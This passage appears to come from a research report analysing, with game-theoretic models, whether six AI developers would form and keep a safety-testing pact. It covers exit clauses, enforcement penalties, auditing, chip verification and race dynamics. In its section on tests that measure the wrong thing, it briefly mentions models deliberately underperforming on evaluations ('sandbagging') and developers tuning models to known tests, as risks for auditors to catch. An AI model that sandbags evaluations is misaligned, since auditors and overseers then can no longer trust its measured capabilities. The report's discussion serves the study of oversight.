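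Renegotiation therefore makes it feasible for a sixth developer to sign, but it weakens the reason to form the initial pact of five. The developers might all sign at once, or they might each wait for the others to sign, so that no pact forms.

The harm from waiting can push everyone to sign. In *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model* (Kováč and Schmidt, 2019), countries that fail to reach an agreement can try again in the next period. Members refuse to sign a small agreement if they expect a better one soon, so a country that holds out delays the agreement for everybody, including itself.

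Suppose the payoffs in the running example are annual and one developer holds out. The other five could sign now and get 13.5 each a year, or go without a pact for a year, getting 5.5 each, and then get 18 each a year once all six sign. They prefer to wait if they value a payoff next year at more than 64% of the same payoff now. If they would wait, the holdout gets 5.5 this year by refusing and 18 by signing, so it signs. The gamma core relied on a similar threat, but this one is more credible because the five only have to delay signing a pact, not dissolve one.

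The argument fails if the five can sign a one-year pact while they wait. They would get 13.5 that year and the holdout 25.5, so holding out would again be worthwhile. Kováč and Schmidt acknowledge that results in such models are sensitive to whether short-term agreements are possible and how the parties negotiate them. They suggest that real negotiations may be just as sensitive.

### Models in which agreements form and dissolve

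Following a pact through repeated changes requires a model in which no agreement is final. Konishi and Ray (2003), in *Coalition formation as a dynamic process*, treat each agreement as binding for one period, after which any group can write a new one. The model assigns a probability to each possible move from one coalition structure to another. Players judge a move by all the payoffs they expect to follow, discounting later ones. In equilibrium, a group moves only if no member expects to lose by it and the group has no other move that all its members prefer.

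One of their examples shows why a player might leave an agreement at an immediate loss. Three players get 2 each in a full agreement. If only players 2 and 3 sign, they get 4 and 1 respectively, and if only players 1 and 2 sign, they get 3 each. All other groups get nothing. Player 2 leaves alone, gets 0 for one period, then signs with player 3 and gets 4 from then on. Leaving benefits player 2 if it values the next period at more than half as much as the present one. An analyst who looked only at the immediate payoff would miss this incentive to leave.

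Konishi and Ray prove that an equilibrium always exists if the number of possible situations is finite, but it may cycle without ever settling. They interpret these cycles as constant renegotiation, in which players replace their agreements as other groups form. Vartiainen shows in *Dynamic coalitional equilibrium* (2011) that an equilibrium that settles exists if moves can also depend on what happened earlier.

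Patience and foresight do not guarantee cooperation either. Konishi and Ray apply their model to the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the opening example with developers A and B. With patient players, cooperation can last, but so can mutual defection if some moves are random.

*A Theory of Gradual Coalition Formation* (1998) proves that renegotiation always leads to a full agreement if players can keep bargaining after carrying out earlier agreements. But groups in that model do not affect outsiders, so the proof does not apply to safety testing.

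### Agreements between groups that have already signed

*Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) builds on Konishi and Ray's approach and allows for spillovers. Its main application is countries linking their carbon markets, but one of its examples is identical to the running example with three developers.

Agreements in this model can be nested. Developers A and B might sign a pact, then later join a wider one with C as a single signatory. If the pact between A and B ends, the wider one ends too, because one of its signatories no longer exists.

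The signatories of each new agreement share the gain it creates over the situation in which only that agreement is missing, so the order of signing affects how much each developer gets. If three developers sign a full pact at once, each gets 4.5. If A and B sign first, they get 3 each and C gets 4.5. Bringing in C then adds 3 to the total, which the three split equally, so A and B end up with 4 each and C with 5.5. The total is 13.5 either way, so any dispute over which full pact to sign is only about shares. The table for six developers uses the same rule, with equal bargaining power.

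A change needs the consent of everyone who signs the new agreement. They consent only if they expect at least as much from it as from continuing to negotiate. They reject a change if some of them could bring about another one that they all prefer, or if any one of them prefers no change. Heitzig shows that players behave this way in a bargaining game with proposals, amendments and a final unanimous vote, as the loss from a failed round approaches zero.

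### A full pact lasts if leaving ends it for everyone

Heitzig proves that players never leave a full pact, however patient they are. If ending the pact requires everyone's consent, they stay because the full pact gives its members the largest total payoff, so they cannot all gain by ending it.

If a single signatory can end the pact, the proof relies on what that signatory could have done before the last developer signed. Suppose five developers signed first and then bought in the sixth, leaving the five with 16 each. One of them might want to end the original pact, which would also end the full one, in the hope that all six would start again and get 18 each. But it could have ended the original pact before the sixth developer joined. Any developer that preferred to do so would have done it then, and the six would never have signed the full pact.

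The result depends heavily on whether the other members stay bound when one leaves. Heitzig does not analyse withdrawals in which they do. In the running example, only this kind of exit gives a developer 25.5 straight away. Heitzig cites the Paris Agreement on climate change as a treaty that any party may leave, but it stayed in force for the other parties when the United States withdrew in 2020. The proof therefore does not cover a testing pact with a similar withdrawal clause.

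### Whether developers ever reach a full pact

From any partial pact, all the developers could move to a full pact in one step and each get more per period than before. They may still refuse, because some hope to join later on better terms. Heitzig proves that they reach a full pact eventually in three cases:

- **There are three players.** After two have signed, the only way back is to dissolve their pact. A player who gained by signing it cannot also gain by undoing it, so the process cannot go round in circles. If one signatory can end a pact, the proof also has to exclude certain exact ties.
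- **The players are very impatient**, and every agreement benefits its signatories. Nobody then gives up a present gain for a better position later.
- **Disputes over shares are small.** Each player's share of the gain from full cooperation has to exceed the most it could win or lose through the order of signing.

With six developers, the theorem on impatience applies only if they value the next period at less than about 1.1% of the present one. The condition on shares also fails. Compared with an equal split of the total, the lone outsider gets 10 more and each of the five signatories gets 2 less. That difference of 12 exceeds each developer's share of the gain from completing the pact, which is only 2.5. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so six patient developers might still reach a full pact.

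The question is harder when developers are patient, because they lose little by holding out for one more period. Faster negotiations have the same effect because they shorten each period.

If players never reach a full pact, they must cycle forever among smaller ones. Heitzig found such a cycle with four players, under an earlier definition of which moves are worth making:

| Pacts in force | A and B, each | C | D |
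|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 112 | 128 |
| A with B | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| A with B, and C with D | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| C with D | 0 | −8 | 8 |

A and B sign a pact to take the gains from C and D, who then sign one to take them back. A and B dissolve their pact, expecting C and D to dissolve theirs, and the cycle starts again. A full pact would yield 256 in total, while the cycle averages 180. But when nobody has signed, A and B refuse a full pact because it would give them only 4 each, and they value the cycle at 32. After A and B have signed, C and D refuse it because they would be the ones to get 4.

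The current definition rules this cycle out by letting any player propose to stay put. Each player's prospects rise and fall over the cycle, so at some point a player would rather stay than move on, and in the model that choice has some chance of happening. Heitzig proves that this prevents any cycle from running on a fixed schedule. Nobody has shown whether a cycle with random moves is possible, so there is no proof that four or more patient players always reach a full pact.

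The cycle also needs payoffs quite unlike those from safety testing. In the running example, a pact between A and B brings C the same benefit whether or not C has signed with D, and Heitzig shows that this rules out the cycle even under the earlier definition. A computer search over hundreds of four-player cases, some with public goods like the running example and others with competing firms, found only equilibria that ended in full pacts. Heitzig has not yet repeated the search under the new definition, and says some of the other arguments about cycles still need rechecking. For developers whose testing benefits everyone, the evidence favours eventual agreement, but it comes from a four-player model in which players can pay one another any amount.

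### Whether developers could make the payments

If payments are limited, a move to a full pact may leave some player worse off, and the players can get stuck in a partial one. Heitzig notes that a limit could also help, by preventing deals within smaller groups that compete with the full pact. In the running example, a group of equals that signs all at once needs no payments, so a limit matters only when signatories want to pay a latecomer to join. If the limit on their total payments were below 7.5, the pact of five would stay as it is.

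Signatories could offer outsiders cash, computing power or staff for testing in return for joining. A rival might spend cash on training a stronger model, so signatories would probably prefer to provide testing staff or tools, although these are worth less to an outsider that already has them. Annual payments that stop if the recipient leaves would also be safer than a single upfront payment.

Competition authorities might object to companies paying a rival to delay its releases. Heitzig warns that a full agreement can be efficient for its members and a cartel from everyone else's point of view.

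### Rules on leaving as contract terms

A contract could let each developer withdraw alone, let any signatory end the whole pact, or require everyone's consent to end it. The table shows what a developer would get immediately after trying to leave a pact that all six had signed at once.

| Contract term | Result when one developer tries to leave | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Each signatory may withdraw, and the rest stay bound | The other five continue | 25.5 |
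| Any signatory may end the whole pact | Nobody has a pact | 5.5 |
| Only all signatories together may end the pact | The full pact continues | 18 |

Letting any signatory end the whole pact deters a developer from leaving to benefit from the others' testing. So does a clause that ends the pact when membership falls below a minimum. The deterrent is weaker if the other five can quickly sign a new pact without the leaver. In Heitzig's model, a developer that expected to gain from such a new pact would not have signed the full one, so the difficulty is in recruiting members rather than keeping them.

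Heitzig recommends requiring everyone's consent where possible, and suggests that software agents could enforce this with escrowed money or bonds that they forfeit if they leave. Companies could use similar arrangements. But if the payoffs are annual, a developer that withdraws while the others continue gains 7.5 every year, so a single bond would have to cover several years' gains.

A pact that is hard to leave also carries a risk that the model omits, because its players make no mistakes and their circumstances never change. Developers could be bound to tests that no longer suit their AI systems, and a single signatory could block the others from leaving. An end date could limit this risk, but as it approached, developers would have to decide again whether to sign.

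None of these terms stops a developer from staying in the pact while doing less testing than it promised. Heitzig's model includes members leaving an agreement but not members breaking one they stay in.

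## Adjusting the prediction for uncertain enforcement

Whether a signatory gains by testing less than it promised depends on the chances that somebody detects the shortfall, that a penalty follows, and that a court or regulator upholds the pact. The predictions so far treated all three as certain.

### How much testing a penalty can enforce

Suppose a pact in the running example requires each signatory to test at level z. A developer that secretly tests at level 1, its best level when acting alone, saves (z² − 1)/2 in costs and loses z − 1 in benefits. Its net gain is (z − 1)²/2. If p is the probability of detection and F is the penalty, cheating doesn't pay as long as pF is at least as large as this gain. This gives:

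**highest enforceable level = 1 + √(2pF)**

If a penalty follows only half of the breaches that auditors detect, the expected penalty is half of pF, so the enforceable level falls.

| Expected penalty, pF | Highest enforceable level | Each developer, full pact | Lone outsider, if the other five sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 13.5 | 15.5 |
| 4.5 | 4 | 16 | 20.5 |
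| 8 | 5 | 17.5 | 25.5 |
| 12.5 | 6 | 18 | 25.5 |

A full pact at level 6 needs an expected penalty of 12.5. If auditors catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to be 25, which is more than the 18 each developer gets from the pact. Even with weak enforcement, at an expected penalty of 2, each developer gains 8 of the 12.5 it could gain from a full pact.

Weak enforcement also makes staying out less attractive. At level 3, a lone outsider gets only 2 more than it would by signing, compared with 7.5 at level 6. This changes little under open membership. The largest stable pact still has three members if pF is at least 2, because three developers would choose level 3 anyway. If pF is lower, it has two.

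When developers bargain over membership, weaker enforcement can bring in the sixth developer. If pF is between 2 and about 2.6, a developer that stayed out would cause the other five to split into a pair and a group of three, so all six sign. But their total payoff is only 81 when pF is 2, compared with 93 when five developers sign a perfectly enforced pact and one stays out. At a pF of 4.5, the sixth developer stays out again.

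### Whether a penalty follows

Detection deters violations only if it has consequences. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies in the White House Accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Because the accord is only a pledge, F may stay at zero even if p rises, unless customers, investors or regulators react to what the auditors find.

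A penalty has to be large enough to deter cheating, and signatories have to believe somebody will impose it. In *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, McEvoy studies one way to meet both conditions, which is to have members pay a deposit in advance. With a 50% chance of detection, each developer in a full pact would have to deposit 25.

Without a deposit, someone has to make the effort to punish violations. In public-good experiments by McEvoy (2012), members and free-riding outsiders could both pay to punish members who broke their commitments, and they were equally likely to do so. Outside developers might therefore help enforce a pact, for instance by reporting breaches. Heavy penalties may also make developers less willing to comply voluntarily. Scott and Stephan's *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*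 cites some evidence from private contracts that coercive sanctions have this effect.

### If a court might strike the pact down

Suppose a court rules on the pact before testing begins. If it strikes the pact down, all six developers act alone and get 5.5 each. If it upholds the pact, they get the payoffs already calculated.

If the court is just as likely to uphold one pact as another, the prediction of who signs does not change. With a 50% chance of being upheld, a full pact is worth 11.75 to each developer instead of 18, and staying out of a pact of five is worth 15.5 instead of 25.5. Both options lose half their gain over 5.5, so risk-neutral developers rank them as before, and the sixth developer still stays out.

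The ranking can change if the court is more likely to uphold some pacts than others. Compared with having no pact, a developer gains 20 by staying out of a five-member pact and 12.5 by joining the full six-member pact. If the court would uphold the five-member pact less than 62.5% as often as the six-member one, joining becomes the better choice. This could happen if a regulator promised to support only a pact that covered the whole industry.

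A court might instead be less likely to uphold a pact among all competitors, because competition law could make it more suspicious of such an agreement. If the court were less than 64% as likely to uphold the six-member pact as the five-member one, even the five signatories would do better without the sixth.

A court may rule on the pact only after a developer has broken it and refused to pay, in which case doubt about the ruling weakens the penalty from the start. If pF is 12.5 but the court has only a 50% chance of upholding the pact, the expected penalty is 6.25. The highest enforceable level falls from 6 to about 4.5, and each developer in a full pact gets about 16.9. Signatories could avoid this by asking for a ruling before they begin.

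### Who pays for monitoring

Barrett argued in 1998 that once a treaty has deterred countries from staying out, compliance costs nothing to enforce. McEvoy and Stranlund replied in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements* (2006), an early version of their 2009 article, that this holds only if countries can see each other's efforts perfectly and at no cost. Otherwise a country can join, cheat and keep the benefits.

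In their model, each country either cuts pollution or does not. Each cut gives every country a benefit of b and costs the country making it c, where c is larger than b. Members pay an independent body to audit them at random. Each member's fee must cover enough audits to make the expected fine equal c − b, the gain from cheating. A pact is worth having only if each member's benefit from all the members' cuts is at least c plus the fee.

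Monitoring costs therefore prevent some pacts from forming, but the pacts that do form have at least as many members as they would if monitoring were free, and usually more. A member has no reason to leave if the pact would then be too small to be worth the fee.

The running example works similarly. Suppose each signatory pays a fixed monitoring fee, penalties are sufficient, anyone may join, and signatories abandon a pact that leaves them worse off than having no pact.

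| Fee per signatory | Largest stable pact | Each signatory, after the fee | Each outsider | Total for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 57 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 5.75 | 7.5 | 41.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 54 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 17.5 | 63 |
| 6 | 5 | 7.5 | 25.5 | 63 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | none outside | 48 |
| 13 | none | – | 5.5 | 33 |

A very small fee reduces the pact from three members to two, because the third was indifferent between joining and staying out. Larger fees increase the size of the stable pact. With a fee of 3, the total for all six developers is higher than with free monitoring, but the developers outside the pact get the whole gain. McEvoy and Stranlund find the same for countries.

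Experiments give reason to doubt that expensive monitoring would bring in more developers. McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008), in *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, tested the theory with groups of ten people who could each produce one unit of a public good. When cheating was impossible and a coalition needed only three members, coalitions formed 96.2% of the time. When members could cheat and had to pay for enforcement, the theory predicted coalitions of six, but they formed only 53.8% of the time.

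When a coalition formed, 31.6% of its members cheated, although the expected fine of 4.8 exceeded the 4.0 they gained by cheating. The groups produced 2.46 units on average instead of the predicted 6. With the same costs and six-member threshold but no chance to cheat, groups produced 3.81. Cheating therefore explains part of the shortfall, and the difficulty of forming a larger coalition explains the rest. If developers behaved similarly, an expected fine pF barely above 12.5 would not secure full compliance with a full pact.

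Groups did much better when a coalition required all ten members. Coalitions then formed 88.5% of the time and produced 6.31 units on average, although members cheated about as often as before.

People with experience of managing a shared resource may do better than these groups. *The endogenous formation of common pool resource coalitions* (Chávez, Murphy and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments with Chilean fishers and with students. The fishers often formed a coalition that included everyone when monitoring was cheap, and they often paid for monitoring. Students formed coalitions less often and rarely paid for monitoring, even when it was profitable. The monitoring was for poaching by outsiders, so the result is weak evidence about cheating by members.

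Agreements among firms are closer to a testing pact. *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2007) models a government that offers not to tax emissions if an industry voluntarily meets the target the tax would achieve. If the agreement's enforcer can monitor and punish only as well as the government can, enforcing the agreement costs at least as much as enforcing the tax. The agreement can be more efficient only if its members pay for enforcement and their enforcer can either monitor much better than the government or impose a higher penalty. An AI industry body might have better access to technical information, but developers would have to give it that access.

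### Penalties only for developers that commit

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* models enforcement in a race between two developers, who each choose safe or unsafe development. Safe development costs more and moves at speed 1, while unsafe development moves at a higher speed s. The first to finish wins a large prize, which the two share if they tie. A developer that wins by unsafe development loses everything with probability r.

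If both are safe, each expects half the prize. If both are unsafe, they finish faster and so earn s times as much per round, but they keep it only with probability 1 − r. Leaving aside smaller costs and benefits, the two are better off being safe if r is above 1 − 1/s. But they tend to choose safety only if r is above 1 − 1/(3s), because a developer that is unsafe against a safe rival takes the whole prize. With s = 1.5, this creates three regions:

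| Risk of disaster, r | Better for the two developers | What they tend to choose without enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Only the middle region needs enforcement. If a regulator punishes all unsafe development, it also slows developers in the low-risk region, where speed is beneficial in the model. Punishing only developers that break a commitment avoids this. The punishment slows the violator's development, and either the other developer or an outside institution can impose it.

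The paper simulates a population of 100 players who tend to copy more successful ones. The option to commit reduces unsafe behaviour in the middle region without suppressing it in the low-risk region. But if punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some players commit and then break their promise. Weaker punishment by an institution also makes behaviour in the middle region less safe.

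The result is hard to apply to six developers. In the model, a player that is willing to commit to safety will act unsafely if its partner refuses, so neither player can free-ride by refusing. In the running example, five developers would keep testing without the sixth, so the sixth could free-ride. The model also assumes that players always detect cheating and that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If disasters also harmed bystanders, safety would be better for society at levels of risk where speed is better in the model.

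### Auditors' mistakes

The chance of detection depends on what a developer is hiding. In the scheme proposed by Brundage and colleagues, auditors at the lowest level can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, but cannot detect intentional concealment. At the next level, they can also catch negligence and selective reporting, but not undisclosed training runs or sophisticated fraud. The third level should catch most concealment. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the third level might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

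A single figure for p can therefore be misleading. Suppose the penalty is 25 and auditors would catch half of all careless shortfalls but only 2% of well-hidden ones. The pact could then enforce level 6 against carelessness but only level 2 against concealment.

Auditors can also accuse a developer that has complied. If they wrongly fail a share a of the compliant developers they audit and wrongly pass a share m of the cheats, cheating raises the expected penalty by only pF(1 − a − m), where p is now the chance of an audit. No pact can work if the two error rates add up to 100% or more. With a at 10% and m at 30%, a full pact needs a pF of about 20.8 instead of 12.5. Each compliant developer then expects to pay about 2.1 in undeserved penalties, which gives it another reason to stay out unless the pact returns the money to its members. McEvoy and Stranlund's treaty model has the same condition.

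Developers usually pay their own auditors, which may make the auditors reluctant to fail them. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that stop companies from choosing whichever auditor is most likely to pass them, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want audit findings to expire when the system changes, since a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

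### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Perfect compliance achieves little if the required tests do not reduce risk. Suppose the tests in a full pact are only half as useful as the ones developers would choose for themselves. At level 6, each developer has a benefit of 18 and a cost of 18, for a net benefit of 0, compared with 5.5 without a pact. It will not add better tests of its own, because one more unit would cost over 6 and bring it a benefit of only 1. At this level, the required tests must be at least 65% as useful as the developers' own for the pact to be better than no pact.

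Developers can make this worse by preparing their models for the known tests. A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own measures and protect them from gaming. From the second level up, they also recommend that auditors use access to the model's internals to investigate sandbagging. But giving auditors more freedom makes it harder for a developer to predict the cost of compliance, which may discourage it from signing.

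### Verifying what developers do with their chips

Auditors cannot check the testing of a model they don't know exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how governments could enforce international agreements by controlling AI chips. Inspectors would need to monitor known data centres, track new chips and find hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations come to require less computing power.

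The paper cites a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed every smaller one. If the owner hides the site, inspectors cannot rule out a data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 such chips. Public information helps, since researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. These findings concern only p, because the paper does not specify what should happen after inspectors detect a violation.

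At a known data centre, inspectors still have to find out what the chips are doing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes attaching a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip that could report what the chip has done or block forbidden uses. To stop a manufacturer from supplying doctored devices, inspectors would examine a random sample in detail. If they checked one device in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 doctored devices.

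Blocking prevents cheating only while the mechanism works. A party that found a way around it could gain a large lead over rivals whose chips were still restricted. With reporting alone, rivals could respond once they detected the breach, but everyone would still have unrestricted chips to race with.

The same paper calculates when two states would keep such an agreement if the only penalty for cheating were the agreement's collapse. Suppose winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as continued cooperation, and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the first to cheat has more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, the threshold falls to 56%. Faster detection discourages cheating by reducing the cheater's head start. The model treats losing the race as no better than catastrophe, and the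 paper acknowledges that this may understate the temptation to cheat.

Both sides also have to trust the processor that does the reporting. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to remove this requirement by fingerprinting all data that enters or leaves a group of chips. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if the data changes. Less technical methods may be available sooner. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with research limits, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, though some are not ready for use.

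Most of these proposals are for agreements between states. Companies have fewer ways to resist inspection, and a court can order them to hand over records, so auditing them might work better. But hardware can at most show that a developer ran a test, not that the test was good.

### How each failure would show

| Failure | What an observer would see |
|---|---|
| Auditors miss cheating | Clean reports, followed by leaks or accidents involving models that the developer did not test properly |
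| No penalty follows | The same developers fail repeated audits and pay nothing |
| A court strikes the pact down | All signatories cut their testing soon after the ruling, including those with clean records |
| Monitoring costs too much | Signatories agree to shorter or rarer audits, or the pact never starts |
| Auditors accuse compliant developers | Second audits often overturn the first, and developers with good records leave |
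| The tests measure the wrong thing | Developers pass thorough audits, but accidents are as common as before |

A clean audit record is the hardest sign to interpret, because it could mean either that everyone complies or that auditors miss breaches. A second team could repeat a random sample of the audits in much greater depth. If routine audits found breaches at 2% of the sampled sites and the deeper ones found them at 10%, routine audits would be catching at most about a fifth of all breaches. The organisers could also check the tests themselves by planting a dangerous ability in a model, giving the model to auditors, and seeing whether the required tests revealed the ability.

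## Adjusting the prediction for non-binding pledges

The expected penalty for breaching a non-binding pledge is zero, so if the developers in the running example made only one decision, each would test at level 1, as if it had promised nothing. But AI developers release models repeatedly, and each can respond to what the others did last time.

### When a breach would end cooperation

Suppose all six developers pledge to test at level 6 in every period and follow a grim trigger strategy. Each keeps its pledge as long as all the others have, and after any breach, all six return to level 1 permanently.

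A developer that keeps the pledge gets 18 per period. If it tests at level 1 instead, it gets 12.5 more that period, which is the gain that the expected penalty had to offset under a binding pact. From the next period on, everyone tests at level 1 and gets 5.5, so the offender loses 12.5 per period compared with keeping the pledge.

Let δ be the weight a developer gives to a payoff in the next period compared with the same payoff now. The later losses are worth 12.5 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …), or 12.5 × δ/(1 − δ). They are at least as large as the gain of 12.5 if:

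**δ ≥ 1/2**

The threshold is the same for any number of pledging developers. If s of them have pledged to test at level s, one that breaches the pledge gains (s − 1)²/2, by the same calculation as for penalties. When cooperation ends, its payoff falls from s²/2 + n − s to n − 1/2, a loss of the same amount. Barrett also found a threshold of one half for treaties with payoffs of this form, whatever the number of countries.

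Less patient developers can still keep a less demanding pledge. With six developers, the highest testing level that a grim trigger can support is 1 + 10δ, capped at 6.

| Weight on the next period, δ | Highest level the pledge can support | Each developer gets per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 13.5 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 0.5 or more | 6 | 18 |

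These figures assume that the others notice a breach after one period. If it stays hidden for L periods, the offender gains 12.5 in each of them and loses 12.5 in every period after that. The gains are worth 12.5 × (1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) and the losses 12.5 × δ^L/(1 − δ), so the pledge holds if:

**δ^L ≥ 1/2**

For L = 4, δ has to be at least 0.84. For L = 12, it has to be at least 0.94.

A company that discounts next year's profits by 10% has an annual weight of 0.9, and would keep the pledge even if a breach stayed hidden for six and a half years. But the weight also has to reflect the chance that one company wins the race outright, which would leave no future cooperation to protect. If that chance is 30% each year, the weight falls to 0.63 and the longest detection delay at which the company would still keep the pledge falls to 18 months. The threat of losing cooperation does not deter a developer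 that expects to win the race by breaching the pledge.

The calculation shows whether a pledge can last, but not which developers would make it. With δ above one half, any group of two to six developers could keep a pledge. A sixth developer that never pledged would get 25.5 per period if the other five kept their pledge anyway, but 5.5 if they treated its refusal as a breach. The analyst still has to judge which the five would do.

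### Whether the others would carry out the threat

After a breach, all six developers would get 5.5 per period by carrying out the threatened punishment and 18 by forgiving the offender and starting again. They would all rather start again, and a developer that foresees this has little reason to keep its promise. Economists therefore ask whether an agreement is renegotiation-proof, meaning that the parties would never all prefer to call off the punishment.

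A punishment can pass this test if the developers that impose it lose nothing by doing so. For example, the offender could test at level 10 for one period while the other five drop to level 2. Total testing is then 20, and subtracting 2 for its own testing still leaves each of the five with 18, so they gain nothing by forgiving early. The same calculation for the offender, with 50 subtracted, gives −30. The offender could refuse and test at level 1, which would give it 10.5, but it would face the same demand in the next period. Accepting is better if δ is at least 0.84.

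This is a lot to ask of a company that has just broken its word. It also cuts total testing from 36 to 20 while the punishment lasts, which increases the risk to anyone an accident might harm. And the offender's extra testing compensates the five only if it makes their own models safer too.

Barrett applied the test to treaties in which each additional unit of pollution cut brings less benefit but costs the same, the case where no treaty is stable under open membership. When countries interact repeatedly, very patient ones can sustain full cooperation, but only up to a certain number of them. In one set of illustrations, reducing the cost of a unit from 0.99 to 0.65 raises that number from 67 to 102, but it also cuts the gain from cooperating by more than half for any given number of countries. As in the one-period model, Barrett concluded that many countries can sustain full cooperation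 only where it adds little. The model does not predict what happens when there are too many countries for full cooperation.

Six developers is well below the limit of 67, but that limit is based on pollution payoffs and assumes that countries care almost as much about the distant future as about the present. For AI companies, patience is probably a tighter constraint than the number of developers.

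### Two firms and a shared risk of disaster

Every period in the running example is the same, whereas in an AI race capabilities and danger both build up over time. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government involvement.

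In the model, each of two firms chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. While it is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk may grow with the firm's distance above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

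The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing pattern, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may go some distance above the threshold but then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and on the threshold, they advance together at speed g.

Which pattern is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant risk of disaster per unit of time that would make racing worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual risk, starting from the threshold. There are two cutoffs:

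**lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)**

**upper cutoff = (1 − g)α**

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth both firms get when they both race instead of both pacing. If the hazard is smaller than this, even jointly the two firms do better by racing, so pacing cannot last. The upper cutoff is the growth one firm gives up by slowing to speed g while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is larger than this, a leading firm on the threshold would rather slow down for a while even though its rival does not.

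With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0:

| Effective hazard | Racing pattern | Pacing pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Equilibrium | Not sustainable |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above 1.0 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

In the middle region, both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can make that happen alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the effective hazard is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3. The leader is on the safety threshold, 0.1 ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader races too, its expected profits are worth 0.3448 times its current profit rate.

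If the leader instead slows to speed 1/2, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then, there is no risk of disaster, and the leader's profit stays level because its own progress offsets the rival's. This period is worth 0.150 to the leader. The leader then resumes racing without its lead, which is worth another 0.189 after discounting. The total of 0.3396 is less than it would get by racing from the start. If the rival would pace after catching up, the same slowdown would be worth about 0.370, and the leader would choose it.

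A pledge might therefore matter most between the two cutoffs, where it could persuade each firm that the other will pace. Below the lower cutoff, a pledge to pace is not believable, and above the upper one, the firms have good reason to pace without it. Faster progress in safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rose from 1/2 to 3/4 and the hazard above the threshold were constant, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5.

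The pacing pattern also avoids part of the objection about renegotiation. If one firm edges ahead, its rival catches up and both firms pace again instead of racing forever, provided the frontier has not moved too far above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a grim trigger, in which any departure leads to racing forever. With these payoffs, the grim trigger supports permanent pacing only at hazards where the pacing pattern already does.

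If safety starts far behind, the leader races forever even in the pacing pattern, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and would take a long time to remove the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh wrote their model for AI firms, so their results need less adapting than results about treaties. But the model has only two firms, so it cannot predict which of six developers would cooperate. If a third firm kept racing, it would set the frontier and expose the other two to disaster however slowly they went. The model does not show whether those two would still hold back. It also assumes that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, whereas developers in the running example choose how much to test.

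### When rivals hide their best models

Companies use new models internally before they release them. In an extension of the formal model, a firm's progress becomes visible only after a fixed lag, when it deploys its AI model. Profits and danger also arrive with deployment. A firm that breaks its promise can then race unseen during the lag and gain a lasting lead before its rival responds.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that pacing fails at every lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, pacing can survive only up to a maximum lag. The table applies their formula to the same example, with a constant hazard above the threshold.

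| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

At a hazard of 0.9, a firm that raced in secret for 0.61 units of time would be 0.30 ahead when its rival noticed. Its profits would be about 36% higher than if the two were level. The table's units are abstract and can't be converted into months, but it shows that near the lower cutoff even a short detection lag is enough to prevent pacing.

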